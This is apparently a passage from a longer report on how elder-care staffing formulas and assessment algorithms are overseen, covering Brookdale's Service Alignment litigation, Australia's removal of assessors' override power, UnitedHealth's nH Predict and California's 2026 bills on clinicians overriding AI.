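Louise Walker, who was 89 and had dementia, fell in her room at the Jacksonville home in April 2021, a few weeks after McNeal's dismissal. Police found that staff had left her alone for two hours and 40 minutes, although the home's policy was to check residents at least every two hours. The carer who found her took 40 minutes to call an ambulance service, and in that time exchanged messages with her boss and looked for paperwork. Walker died of a brain haemorrhage four days later.

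State investigators cited Brookdale for neglect because of poor supervision and the slow response. They are not reported to have found that Service Alignment caused the death. Brookdale denied responsibility, and its lawyers pointed out that the family's medical expert could not say a faster response would necessarily have saved her.

It is hard to tell how much the formula contributed to what happened that night. The medication technician had gone home early with permission, so the home had fewer people on duty than planned, regardless of the forecast. The remaining carer spoke limited English and was on her fourth 12-hour night shift of the week. A higher staffing forecast might have left someone to cover, but better training or an instruction to call 911 might have helped as much.

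In Destin, Florida, a resident froze to death in a courtyard on Christmas Day 2020 after more than 12 hours unattended. A carer told police that the home had too few staff. The Washington Post says it is unclear whether the formula played any role. The AI Incident Database entry links the formula to "multiple incidents of neglect, injuries, and deaths", but its only source is the same Post article, so it does not independently confirm the link.

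### What the courts decided, and what they left open

Residents of Brookdale's California homes sued the company in 2017, in *Stiner v. Brookdale*, over staffing and disability access. To sue as a class, they had to show that a court could decide their claims together. An expert for the residents estimated that six homes had, on average, 41.5% fewer staff hours a day than they needed.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2023), Judge Haywood Gilliam admitted that evidence but refused to certify a staffing class. He reasoned that residents needed different help and that the homes did not all staff in the same way, and he cited Brookdale's evidence that its executive directors, who manage the homes, kept discretion over staffing. The refusal concerned whether thousands of residents could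 share one trial, so it doesn't establish that the homes had enough carers.

The same order certified a smaller class of wheelchair and scooter users over Brookdale's transport policy. In July 2024 Gilliam partly granted a later request for certification, approving three more groups, one for each of three homes, according to *Stiner v. Brookdale* by Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld, the residents' lawyers. Those groups concerned access to the buildings, so the ruling did not revive the staffing class.

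A similar case against a rival chain, *Heredia v. Sunrise Senior Living*, went the other way when a federal appeals court upheld the class in August 2023. Gordon and Vu report evidence in that case that Sunrise's staff had little discretion to vary carers' hours. Chains therefore have a legal reason to emphasise local discretion, even if managers have no money to exercise it.

The *Stiner* settlement won final approval on 24 October 2025, according to Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld (2025). Most of it concerns ramps, showers and transport, but some terms cover staffing at two homes, San Ramon and Scotts Valley. *Declaration of Gay Crosthwait Grunfeld in Support of Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion*, by the residents' lawyer (Grunfeld, 2025), includes the full text. The two homes must consider the building's layout, employees' experience and the executive director's reasonable discretion, as well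 as the assessments, when they set staff levels. Twice a year for two years, each director or a deputy must report any month in which care hours fell below the Service Alignment benchmark and explain why.

This rightly requires a home to justify having too few staff. But the report uses the disputed benchmark as its standard. In the example above, a home with two carers every evening would meet it and have nothing to explain, despite being seven hours of work short each night. The reports are also confidential, so families won't see them.

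Brookdale also agreed to keep warning residents in its California contracts that a change in their care plan "may not result in a change in the level of staff". A resident can therefore pay for more help without the home adding any carers.

In a separate case, Patricia Templin, a shareholder, sued Brookdale's directors and executives in 2021 for relying on the formula. A Tennessee judge approved a settlement on 9 July 2025 that required governance reforms and $1.9 million for her lawyers (Bonvissuto, 2025, *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees*). Brookdale Senior Living's *Summary Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2025) promises a more effective and responsive board and says the defendants admit no wrongdoing. It does not mention giving managers more authority over staffing.

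Neither settlement decided whether Service Alignment left homes short of staff.

### Ignoring a high forecast

Emeritus, a chain that Brookdale acquired in 2014, faced nearly the opposite accusation. Its staff assessed residents with the wE Care program, and Emeritus used the results to set each resident's level of care, which affected the price. Residents alleged that the company ignored those assessments when it set staffing and instead used labour budgets and profit targets.

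Healey (2015), the residents' lawyer, set out the proposed terms in *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement*. Emeritus and Brookdale denied liability but agreed to pay $13 million to a class of about 19,000 current and former residents. They also agreed to stop using wE Care by the end of 2015, and to instruct their Californian homes not to tell prospective residents that wE Care determined staffing.

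None of those settlement terms required Brookdale to add carers. If the allegation was true, the settlement removed both a misleading promise and the assessments that could have exposed a staff shortage. A better remedy would have kept the assessments and required Brookdale to publish its staffing levels alongside them.

Brookdale has faced criticism for both errors. While it was moving homes onto Service Alignment, Kelly Rubin, who oversaw the staffing system, warned regional managers by email that the formula would show that some homes needed more employees, but said no home would get more than two additional full-time staff, whatever the result. Rubin later said she had expected increases because Brookdale already tended to staff more heavily than the roughly 500 homes it had acquired, and that the message was meant to help managers evaluate the new system's guidance. Distrusting a sudden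 change in a formula's output is reasonable, but a cap of two would limit overdue increases as well as mistaken ones.

The managers who disputed a low forecast wanted to override it upward, and reportedly had to justify doing so. The cap was also an override, but a downward one, set in advance by someone who could not have assessed all the residents it affected.

Similar accusations have been common. McKnight's Senior Living lists settlements by Aegis Living for $16.25 million, Atria for $6.4 million and Oakmont for $9 million, in suits over how the companies set their staffing. These settlements don't prove the accusations, since companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial they might win, but the number of cases suggests that the problem extends beyond Brookdale's formula.

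### Current tools and legal minimums

Brookdale was still using Service Alignment benchmarks when it settled *Stiner* in 2025. The order that added 20% to assessed time keeps the same basic method, but it also compares the result with the hours staff worked over two weeks. This comparison would catch a chain that assessed needs and then staffed to a budget. It could miss a home with spare carers on weekdays and too few on Sunday nights, because it uses a two-week total.

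Simulation can handle this better. Dale Schroyer, an engineer, produced the 41.5% estimate in *Stiner* by running more than 1.3 million tests in a program called MedModel, using floor plans and records from the six homes. The program simulates a shift event by event, so it can show what happens when two residents at opposite ends of a building need help at once. Brookdale objected that Schroyer had used unverified assumptions and invalid data and had skipped important checks. Those are fair objections to raise about any simulation, but Gilliam found them unpersuasive and accepted Schroyer's explanations for the purpose of deciding class certification.

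A learned model could instead forecast staffing from past shifts, so no one would have to time showers. But past rotas record how many people the home employed, which may be fewer than it needed. A model trained on ten years of short-staffed evenings would accurately forecast the same low staffing. To estimate need, the developers would require data on late care, missed showers and unanswered calls, which are the records staff are least likely to keep on a busy shift.

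The law provides only a weak check on any of these tools. Federal law sets no staffing minimum for assisted living, and in 2024 The Washington Post found that only 13 states had one. For nursing homes, federal law at the end of 2026 generally requires "sufficient" staff and some limited nurse cover but sets no hourly ratio, although states can require more.

Brookdale says its formula sets staffing above state minimums where they exist. In a Tennessee lawsuit, an expert for residents examined timesheets from 2016 to 2022 at seven of Brookdale's North Carolina homes. The expert found that all seven fell below the state's minimum in at least 10% of shifts, and four did so in at least a third. Brookdale's expert replied that the analysis left out people such as cooks who had helped with care when they had time. But a home shouldn't rely on that kind of help to meet the legal minimum for carers.

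### Who should own a staffing forecast

The manager of the home should make the final decision on staffing, because the manager knows the building and the residents and has to fill the rota. The manager also needs money to spend above the forecast without asking anyone first. Otherwise, the manager would be blamed for staffing problems without being able to fix them.

A shift leader can immediately move a carer from a quiet floor, postpone cleaning, or ask someone to stay late. Postponing chores matters in a chain like Brookdale, where carers also do laundry and serve meals. McNeal said that a resident in Jacksonville wandered outside at about 11:30 p.m. while her carer was doing laundry, and staff did not find her until nearly 7 a.m. A shift leader should also be able to call in one extra worker without permission, up to a monthly limit that the manager sets.

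Managers decide whether to use overtime or agency staff and whether to pause new admissions. Only head office can fund permanent posts, correct the standard task times or lift a cap like Rubin's. Head office also writes the bonus scheme, and a bonus that shrinks whenever a manager exceeds the forecast penalizes managers for using the discretion the company says they have.

A request for more staff should name the shift, the hours needed and the care that residents are missing. Someone who controls the budget should answer within an hour if the request is for that night, and within a week or two if it is for a permanent post. If no answer comes in time, the manager should be able to bring in the extra carer until it does. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, an extra eight-hour shift every day for two weeks costs $2,240, which a chain can afford to lose while it checks whether the manager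 is right.

Every manager would like more staff and someone has to control costs, as head offices will point out. Brookdale had lost money in all but one of the 19 years before the 2024 investigation. But the company could test requests by sending someone to time the work, as it did in Chicago, and would soon learn which managers exaggerate. If it agrees that a home needs another carer but can't pay for one, the home should admit fewer residents or stop selling care it can't deliver.

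Whoever refuses a manager's request should sign the refusal, give the reason, and say which work the home should stop doing. Otherwise carers have to choose which resident goes without a shower, and they will probably be blamed if something goes wrong. The manager should be able to take a refusal to someone outside the chain of budget holders, such as a board member in charge of quality. She also needs protection from retaliation, which California's 2026 bills address, because without it her safest course will be to stop making requests.

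For each disputed shift, the home should keep in one record the forecast, the number of carers the manager asked for, the number who worked, and the care that residents missed. Comparing the forecast with the number who worked is enough to show when a chain ignores a high forecast. It can't show when a forecast is too low, because a home that follows it will appear fully staffed. To detect that, head office also needs the manager's number and the missed care. If a dozen homes ask for extra time to shower residents with dementia, head office should change the standard time for all of them.

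## Australia's home-care assessment algorithm after assessors lost the power to override

This case concerns public funding for care in people's own homes. It is relevant to care homes because Australia removed assessors' power to override an elder-care algorithm, and an ombudsman and a Senate committee then investigated and recommended restoring that power. Since 1 November 2025, assessors who disagree with a person's level of home-care funding have had no discretion to change it, whereas Brookdale's managers had discretion at least on paper.

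### From answers to a funding level

Support at Home is the national programme that pays for nursing, help with showering, cleaning and similar services. It has eight ongoing levels. In November 2025, yearly budgets ranged from about A$10,700 at level 1 to about A$78,100 at level 8, and level 4 provided about A$7,700 more than level 3.

An assessor talks to the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, along with results from any of 11 established tests that seem relevant. The software calculates a funding level, and a separate algorithm rates how urgent the case is. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe a calculation that starts with what the person can do, then factors in how well her present arrangements meet her needs, and finally adjusts for complications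 that others with similar abilities don't have. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two stages but omit the equations for the third.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, and the same answers should always produce the same level. But the third stage uses regression equations, whose weights normally come from past data. That stage is probably closer to a learned model with weights that stay fixed until someone revises them.

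An official called an assessment delegate then makes the legal decision. Delegates without clinical training can approve only entry-level help, equipment and home modifications, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026). Even a clinical delegate has to approve the ongoing level the tool produces.

### How the override disappeared

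The department ran a three-month trial from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, gave its opinion on the understanding that a human might still make the final funding decision, and did not examine whether the tool was good enough to work without one. It also thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding.

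Officials later told a Senate hearing that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget, released in May 2024, to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The removal took effect only with the new programme, and guidance in May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's result. Assessors could easily have expected to keep a power that the government had already decided to take away. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

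The department published a revised assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. In its talking points for that day, the department told assessment organisations that an assessor recommending ongoing home support "must" accept the tool's result. The requirement also applied to First Nations applicants, although assessors could use culturally appropriate tests.

The override button stayed in the software, and assessors could still use it to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. Although the programme is meant to support people at home, an assessor could override the tool to recommend that someone move into a care home, but could not raise that person from level 3 to level 4 to help them stay out of one.

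### A year of inquiries

The Senate ordered an inquiry three days after the programme started (Senate Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*). In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened a separate investigation of the assessment tool. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the Ombudsman's investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews.

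In mid-2026 the department introduced a function for reopening an assessment and editing the answers. HelloCare considered this a modest administrative fix because the assessor still couldn't change the result directly.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The governing Labor party opposed it. Egan reported the same day that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight (*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and a campaign petition accuses the government of blocking it there (*End algorithm-only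 aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*).

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments, many of them unlawfully. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the algorithms behind them and give people a way to seek review. It also wanted the government to appoint a body to audit such decisions.

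The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

A month later the Senate committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the committee's report as an interim one that called for immediate legislation and blamed the tool for severe delays. The tool can't be the only cause of delay, because the Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, before Support at Home had begun.

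The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of that year.

### Why a government might want no exceptions

The department argues that the tool gives people with similar needs the same funding. If assessors can adjust results, a person's funding level depends partly on who assesses them and perhaps on how forcefully their relatives argue, so someone with no relatives to argue for them could get less.

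The other half of the argument is about money. Suppose 100,000 people receive ongoing funding, and assessors raise one in ten from level 3 to level 4. That adds about A$77 million a year, enough to fund another 3,500 people at level 3. If the budget is fixed, those 3,500 people wait longer, and assessors don't meet them when deciding whether to raise someone else's level. In a care home, by contrast, a nurse who looks in on a "low risk" resident uses ten minutes of staff time rather than national funding.

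Research on prediction also supports rules over clinical judgement. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones, and found the mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Researchers could check those predictions against what happened later, but a funding level is harder to check because nobody observes the "right" level afterwards.

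Paul Meehl, who started this line of research in the 1950s, allowed for an exception. He thought that if a formula predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the man has just broken his leg, a clinician should ignore the formula. Meehl also warned that clinicians find such exceptions too often, so the exception has to be a specific fact that the formula leaves out.

### What the critics have shown

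Motor neurone disease is a good candidate for such an exception because it gradually paralyses the muscles, and someone who can manage today may need help with everything within months. In March 2026 the opposition senator Paul Scarr (Scarr, in *Senate Speech*) raised the case of a person with the disease who had sought more support and been let down by the tool's result. MND Australia, the patient group, wants assessors to be able to override results that are clearly wrong, and cites the regional geriatric medicine society's judgement that the algorithm is not clinically robust.

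Giving equal funding for equal answers is fair only if the questions cover what matters. Two people may walk equally well today while one is declining quickly. If the tool gives too little weight to that decline, treating them the same is consistent but unfair.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. They can compound, but independent errors in a total partly cancel out. The bigger danger is that near the boundary between two levels, one doubtful answer can move a person's budget by thousands of dollars. The article's stronger criticism is that no studies show how well the results predict the services people need or what happens to them.

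Scarr also argued that the ban on overriding appeared in a user guide, while the rule on funding levels did not mention overrides. The department held that the rule fixes the criteria so tightly that no other level is lawful. The Ombudsman agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace a result. If so, better guidance can't solve the problem, and Parliament has to change the law.

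The Senate's bill would restore only some of assessors' discretion, because they could raise a result but not lower it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had under-identified a person's needs or priority. This protects applicants, but it also makes the government's concern about cost more reasonable, because every override would add to spending.

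A workable compromise would let an assessor propose a different level and name the fact that the tool missed, with a clinical delegate who has not met the family approving or refusing the change. The department could compare override rates between assessors. If most raise 5% of results and one raises 30%, the department should find out why. It had already planned to monitor overrides from November 2025, so it could have supervised them instead of abolishing them.

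### Nobody knows how often the tool is wrong

In the report, the Ombudsman criticises the administration of the system. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so critics go too far when they cite the report as proof that the algorithm systematically underestimates need.

Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but these two figures can't give an error rate because nobody collected the examples systematically. Providers also have a financial interest in the results, since they earn more when their clients receive more funding.

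Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while 215 requests for review were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Leaving out the last two groups, reviewers changed 59% of decisions. That rate is worrying, but people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. Many people with wrong results will also never ask for a review, because applicants have only 28 days and may be very ill.

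The department has defended the tool by citing the 2023 trials and the 2024–25 assessments, while Aged Care Guide reports evidence at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before rollout. Both may be right, because the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The trials may therefore have tested the questions without checking the levels that the final rules assign.

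The independent review could settle much of the argument with a fairly cheap study, in which two experienced clinicians separately assess each of a few hundred randomly chosen applicants without seeing the tool's result. If the clinicians disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the tool, discretion will add a lot of variation and probably little accuracy. If they usually agree with each other and the tool usually gives a lower result, the critics are right. The sample should include extra people with rapidly progressing illnesses, because a random sample would contain too few of them to show a clear pattern.

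Outsiders also need to be able to reproduce the calculation. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. A year later the Ombudsman said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". The descriptions differ because the department could see more of the algorithm than outsiders could. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure whether experts could use the new information to reproduce people's results.

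### Responsible for the answers, powerless over the result

At a Senate hearing, Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it took no account of their qualitative input. According to the department's papers, assessors use clinical judgement when they choose tests, talk to applicants and record their needs, but must then accept the level the tool assigns. When results look wrong, the department has pointed to what assessors entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this missed the point.

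The department is partly right. An assessor who forgets to test a confused applicant's memory can get a wrong result from a good rule. In the first half of the 2023 trial, very few assessors used the memory tests, and the department had to remind them. Assessors should be accountable for mistakes like that.

But the rule can also give a poor result from accurate answers. The assessor has then done the job properly, and the delegate who signs the decision has no lawful alternative. Neither is the decision owner in any useful sense, because neither has the authority to decide differently. The people who chose the questions, weights and boundaries decided in advance for everyone who would ever give those answers. The department should therefore be accountable for the results of accurate answers, even though an assessor's name is on the file.

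Even if Parliament never restores the override, assessors should be able to record when they disagree with a result and why. This would cost almost nothing and would not change anyone's funding. After a year, the department would know which illnesses and circumstances most often led trained assessors to disagree with the result. Without such a record, the department can't tell whether an assessor accepted a result because she agreed with it or because she had to.

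### Changing the answers to change the result

Assessors can reopen answers to correct mistakes. But if this is the only way to affect the result, a conscientious assessor may also be tempted to enter something false. Suppose an applicant with motor neurone disease can still walk 50 metres alone, and the tool puts her at level 3, but her assessor thinks she will need level 5 within weeks. The levels are invented, but an assessor could realistically face this choice between accepting a result that seems too low and changing a true answer to raise it.

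| | Override with a reason | Edited answer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, as recorded | 50 metres alone | Needs help |
| Level the tool calculates | 3 | 5 |
| Level she receives | 5 | 5 |
| Reason on file | Rapidly progressing disease | None |
| Disagreements the department can count | 1 | 0 |

The edit could harm her, even though it doesn't change her funding and may seem kind. Her care provider now has a record that she can't walk alone, and might plan her care around that. If she loses the ability to walk before her next assessment, the assessment won't show the decline.

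The damage also spreads to other applicants. The department monitors the tool's results and used earlier assessments to revise the algorithm. If assessors edit answers whenever the level seems too low, the tool will appear to work well for the people it fails. A future version based on those false answers could treat people who "need help" walking as more mobile than they are, and give them less support.

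Editing answers also makes funding inconsistent, because an assessor willing to bend an answer gets her clients more funding than an honest colleague does. Nobody can see these edits, whereas open overrides could be compared with one another. The assessor also takes a personal risk, because the department can rightly blame her for an inaccurate assessment.

A safer version of the editing function would record the original answer, the new answer, the time of the change and the evidence for it. An assessor who finds an overlooked hospital letter has a reason to change an answer. If her only new information is the tool's result, she disagrees with the rule, and the software should let her record that disagreement separately.

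### nH Predict, and an override that staff were discouraged from using

Australia's ban on overrides is easy to see, but an employer can discourage them less visibly by telling staff they are free to disagree with a prediction and then judging them by how closely they follow it. Reporters and former employees have accused the American insurance group UnitedHealth of doing this with nH Predict, a tool that compares patients with past cases to estimate how long each will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital.

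In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the tool, had set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length and later tightened it to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five. If the target applied to a case manager's average, one patient could stay longer only if another left early.

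UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. That could be true of the formal procedure and still be misleading about the job in practice. A case manager who examines a patient and concludes that she needs another week is allowed to argue for it, but the case manager's target discourages doing so. A low override rate under such a target would not show that staff trusted the tool or that it was accurate. California's 2026 bills address whether staff should have a legal right to override.

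The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth the same month, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They alleged that the company used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. As with the Australian reviews, that rate covers only people who appealed, so it is not the tool's error rate.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, so the surviving contract claim concerns whether they did, which the ruling did not settle. If the reported targets were real, case managers had little discretion, because they had to finish within five hours of the prediction.

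## California's 2026 bills on overriding clinical software, and who is liable

On 30 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, acted on two bills about health workers who disagree with software. He signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have stopped employers from punishing workers for using that judgement. AB 2575 would also have limited how far a software company or care provider could blame a worker for not overriding the software. From January 2027, nurses in Californian nursing homes will therefore have a clearer right to disagree with a prediction, but no new protection if their employer objects.

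### What the two bills require

AB 1979 applies whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires the facility to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". It also bars the facility from using AI to do clinical work that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it.

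The law doesn't define reasonable steps. A nurse presumably needs to know that she may reject an output and be able to change the care that follows from it. A nursing home would have trouble showing that it had complied if it allowed this but judged nurses by how often they agreed with the software, as UnitedHealth's managers reportedly did with case managers.

Enforcement of AB 1979 looks weak because the bill sets no fine and gives nurses no complaint procedure of their own. The state's medical boards can act against physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a breach amounts to practising without a licence. Regulators also keep their existing powers.

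The April version of AB 2575 required employers to give workers a written notice about the software they used, including that they could override it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). By June the sponsors had replaced the notice with a list of systems, available on request, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows. The version that reached Governor Newsom included neither the notice nor the list.

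That final version, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), declared that workers giving direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement. Employers could not retaliate "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output". This protected a nurse who followed the software as well as one who overrode it, whether the nurse raised or lowered its result. The Australian Senate's bill, by contrast, would only let assessors raise a result. A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws.

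The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow her employer's written procedures, unless a procedure required her to accept the software's output. A rule that nurses must examine a resident before dismissing an alert would probably still have been allowed, because it leaves the conclusion to the nurse.

Under the last part of AB 2575, a company that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software could not argue in a lawsuit that a worker's failure to override it was "a superseding cause severing the defendant's liability". A superseding cause is a later act so decisive that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer legally responsible.

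Neither bill defines "override", but both cover only AI systems. Neither would cover a nurse who departs from a paper checklist, even though that is an override in the ordinary sense.

### The union, the hospitals and the veto

The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills. Its president, Sandy Reding, argued in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, and that "the corporations want machines to overrule us". The union also wanted to stop companies from scapegoating nurses for harm caused by the companies' software. A formal right to override software might not be enough, as the case of the UC Davis nurse who felt she had to obey a sepsis alert illustrates.

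Hospitals and their allies opposed AB 2575 in a letter to senators dated 18 August, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026). They objected that workers could override software without review or supervision, and they expected employers to face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. After the veto, the association's summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, maintained that the bill would have barred a hospital from taking adverse action "even when a patient is harmed".

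The final text doesn't support that summary. If a nurse dismisses an illness alert without looking at the resident, who turns out to have sepsis, the employer could discipline the nurse for failing to assess the resident, because the discipline would not be "solely" for the override. The hospitals' argument is stronger when a nurse examines the resident carefully and wrongly decides that she is well. The employer may believe it is punishing poor judgement, while the nurse believes the punishment is for disagreeing with the software, and someone has to decide which was the reason.

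According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom argued in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The bill tried to avoid this by excusing the Commissioner from a final ruling on whether the worker had met the standard of care. But the Commissioner would find it hard to judge whether an employer's stated reason was genuine without some idea of what a competent nurse would have done. The objection is reasonable, though the legislature could meet it by having the nursing board advise the Commissioner. Newsom did not discuss the lawsuit clause in the message.

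Support in the legislature was also thin. On 28 August, 18 senators voted for AB 2575, 10 voted against and 12 did not vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). The bill needed votes from 21 of the 40 senators, so it failed that day, but it passed three days later.

In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, the union said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI, which overstates the effect because California law already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about patient safety. The law presumes retaliation if the facility knew of the complaint and punished the worker within 120 days. Nurses who override a score therefore have some protection if they also report the software as unsafe, and less if they don't.

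Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. One of the new laws stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). This could matter in care homes with sensors, where a manager who wants to dismiss a carer because the system logged 40 unanswered alerts would have to look into what the carer was doing at the time.

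### Which homes, workers and tools AB 1979 covers

AB 1979 covers nursing homes because it takes its definition of "health facility" from section 1250 of California's Health and Safety Code, which names skilled nursing facilities, the legal term for most nursing homes. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) summarises the general definition as a place that cares for people admitted for 24 hours or longer.

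AB 1979 places no duty on assisted living homes, even those that employ nurses and buy the same software as a nursing home. California licenses them separately, as "residential care facilities for the elderly", through the social services department. A doctor's practice that treats assisted living residents does have its own duty under AB 1979.

Care assistants do not get the law's protection for independent judgement in either setting. It applies to people licensed or certified under Division 2 of the Business and Professions Code, such as registered nurses and vocational nurses (California's name for practical nurses). Certified nurse assistants are not covered because they get their certificates under the Health and Safety Code.

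The ban on AI directing unlicensed staff in licensed work is the part relevant to assistants. Software can remind an assistant to walk with a resident at three o'clock, but it can't guide her through a clinical assessment that the law reserves for a nurse. A nursing home with no nurse on site at night therefore can't replace the nurse on the telephone with a chatbot that tells the assistant whether a breathless resident needs a doctor.

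AB 1979 also doesn't cover many of the tools in use. It applies to AI systems, which California defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so a fixed scoring rule isn't covered. The July version of the bill covered a wider class of automated systems, including scores from statistical modelling, but the legislature narrowed it. The Sydney dashboard would be a borderline case, because its weights came from a learned model but a nurse can add up the points by hand.

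The final definition probably excludes staffing forecasts too, since it concerns clinical decisions about timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. The California Nurses Association had wanted to deal with them, and its March fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), lists staffing systems among the AI that employers were introducing.

| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Covered | Covered |
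| Assisted living | Not covered | Probably covered, if residents count as patients |
| Nurses | Facility must preserve their judgement | No retaliation for overriding or relying on AI |
| Care assistants | AI may not direct them in licensed work | Lawsuit clause covers them; retaliation clause may not |
| Fixed scoring rules | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Staffing forecasts | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

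AB 2575 would have reached further because its retaliation clause applied to employers in general. That clause mentions "professional judgment" and "scope of practice", and it is unclear whether an assistant has either, but the lawsuit clause expressly included unlicensed health workers. Neither bill would have helped a Californian manager in the position of Brookdale's managers, since the dispute would concern a fixed staffing formula.

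### A low fall score and a broken hip

Suppose that in 2027 a California nursing home uses a machine-learning model to score residents' risk of falling. A nursing assistant notices that an 84-year-old resident is unsteady, but sees that her risk score is low and lets her walk to the bathroom alone. The resident falls and breaks her hip. Her family sues the home and the software developer.

AB 1979 does not protect the assistant's own judgement, so compliance depends on what the home allowed its nurses to do. If a nurse could change the resident's precautions whatever the score, the home has probably complied. If the score automatically set the care plan and no nurse could alter it, the home is probably in breach. The home may also be in breach if the software itself gave the assistant an assessment that the resident could walk unaided, and the law reserves that assessment for a nurse. AB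 1979 gives the family no right to sue, so they would rely on ordinary negligence law and could cite any breach in support.

AB 2575 would have helped the assistant only if she counted as using professional judgement, in which case the home could not have punished her solely for relying on the score. To see the bill's effect on the lawsuit, suppose a jury sets damages at $600,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the home's managers, 20% to the assistant and 30% to the developer. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the home would pay the assistant's share as well as its own.

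| What the jury accepts (invented figures) | Home's share | Developer's share | Could the developer have argued this under AB 2575? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault as above | $420,000 | $180,000 | Yes |
| The assistant's failure to override ends the developer's liability | $600,000 | $0 | No |
| The assistant was 40% at fault and the developer only 10% | $540,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

The developer gains much more than the home does by blaming the home's assistant, because the home pays for her mistakes anyway. AB 2575 would have blocked the argument that eliminates the developer's share of liability, but not the one that cuts it by two-thirds, because the bill still allowed evidence of other people's fault. It also allowed a developer to show that it had warned the home about the software's limits.

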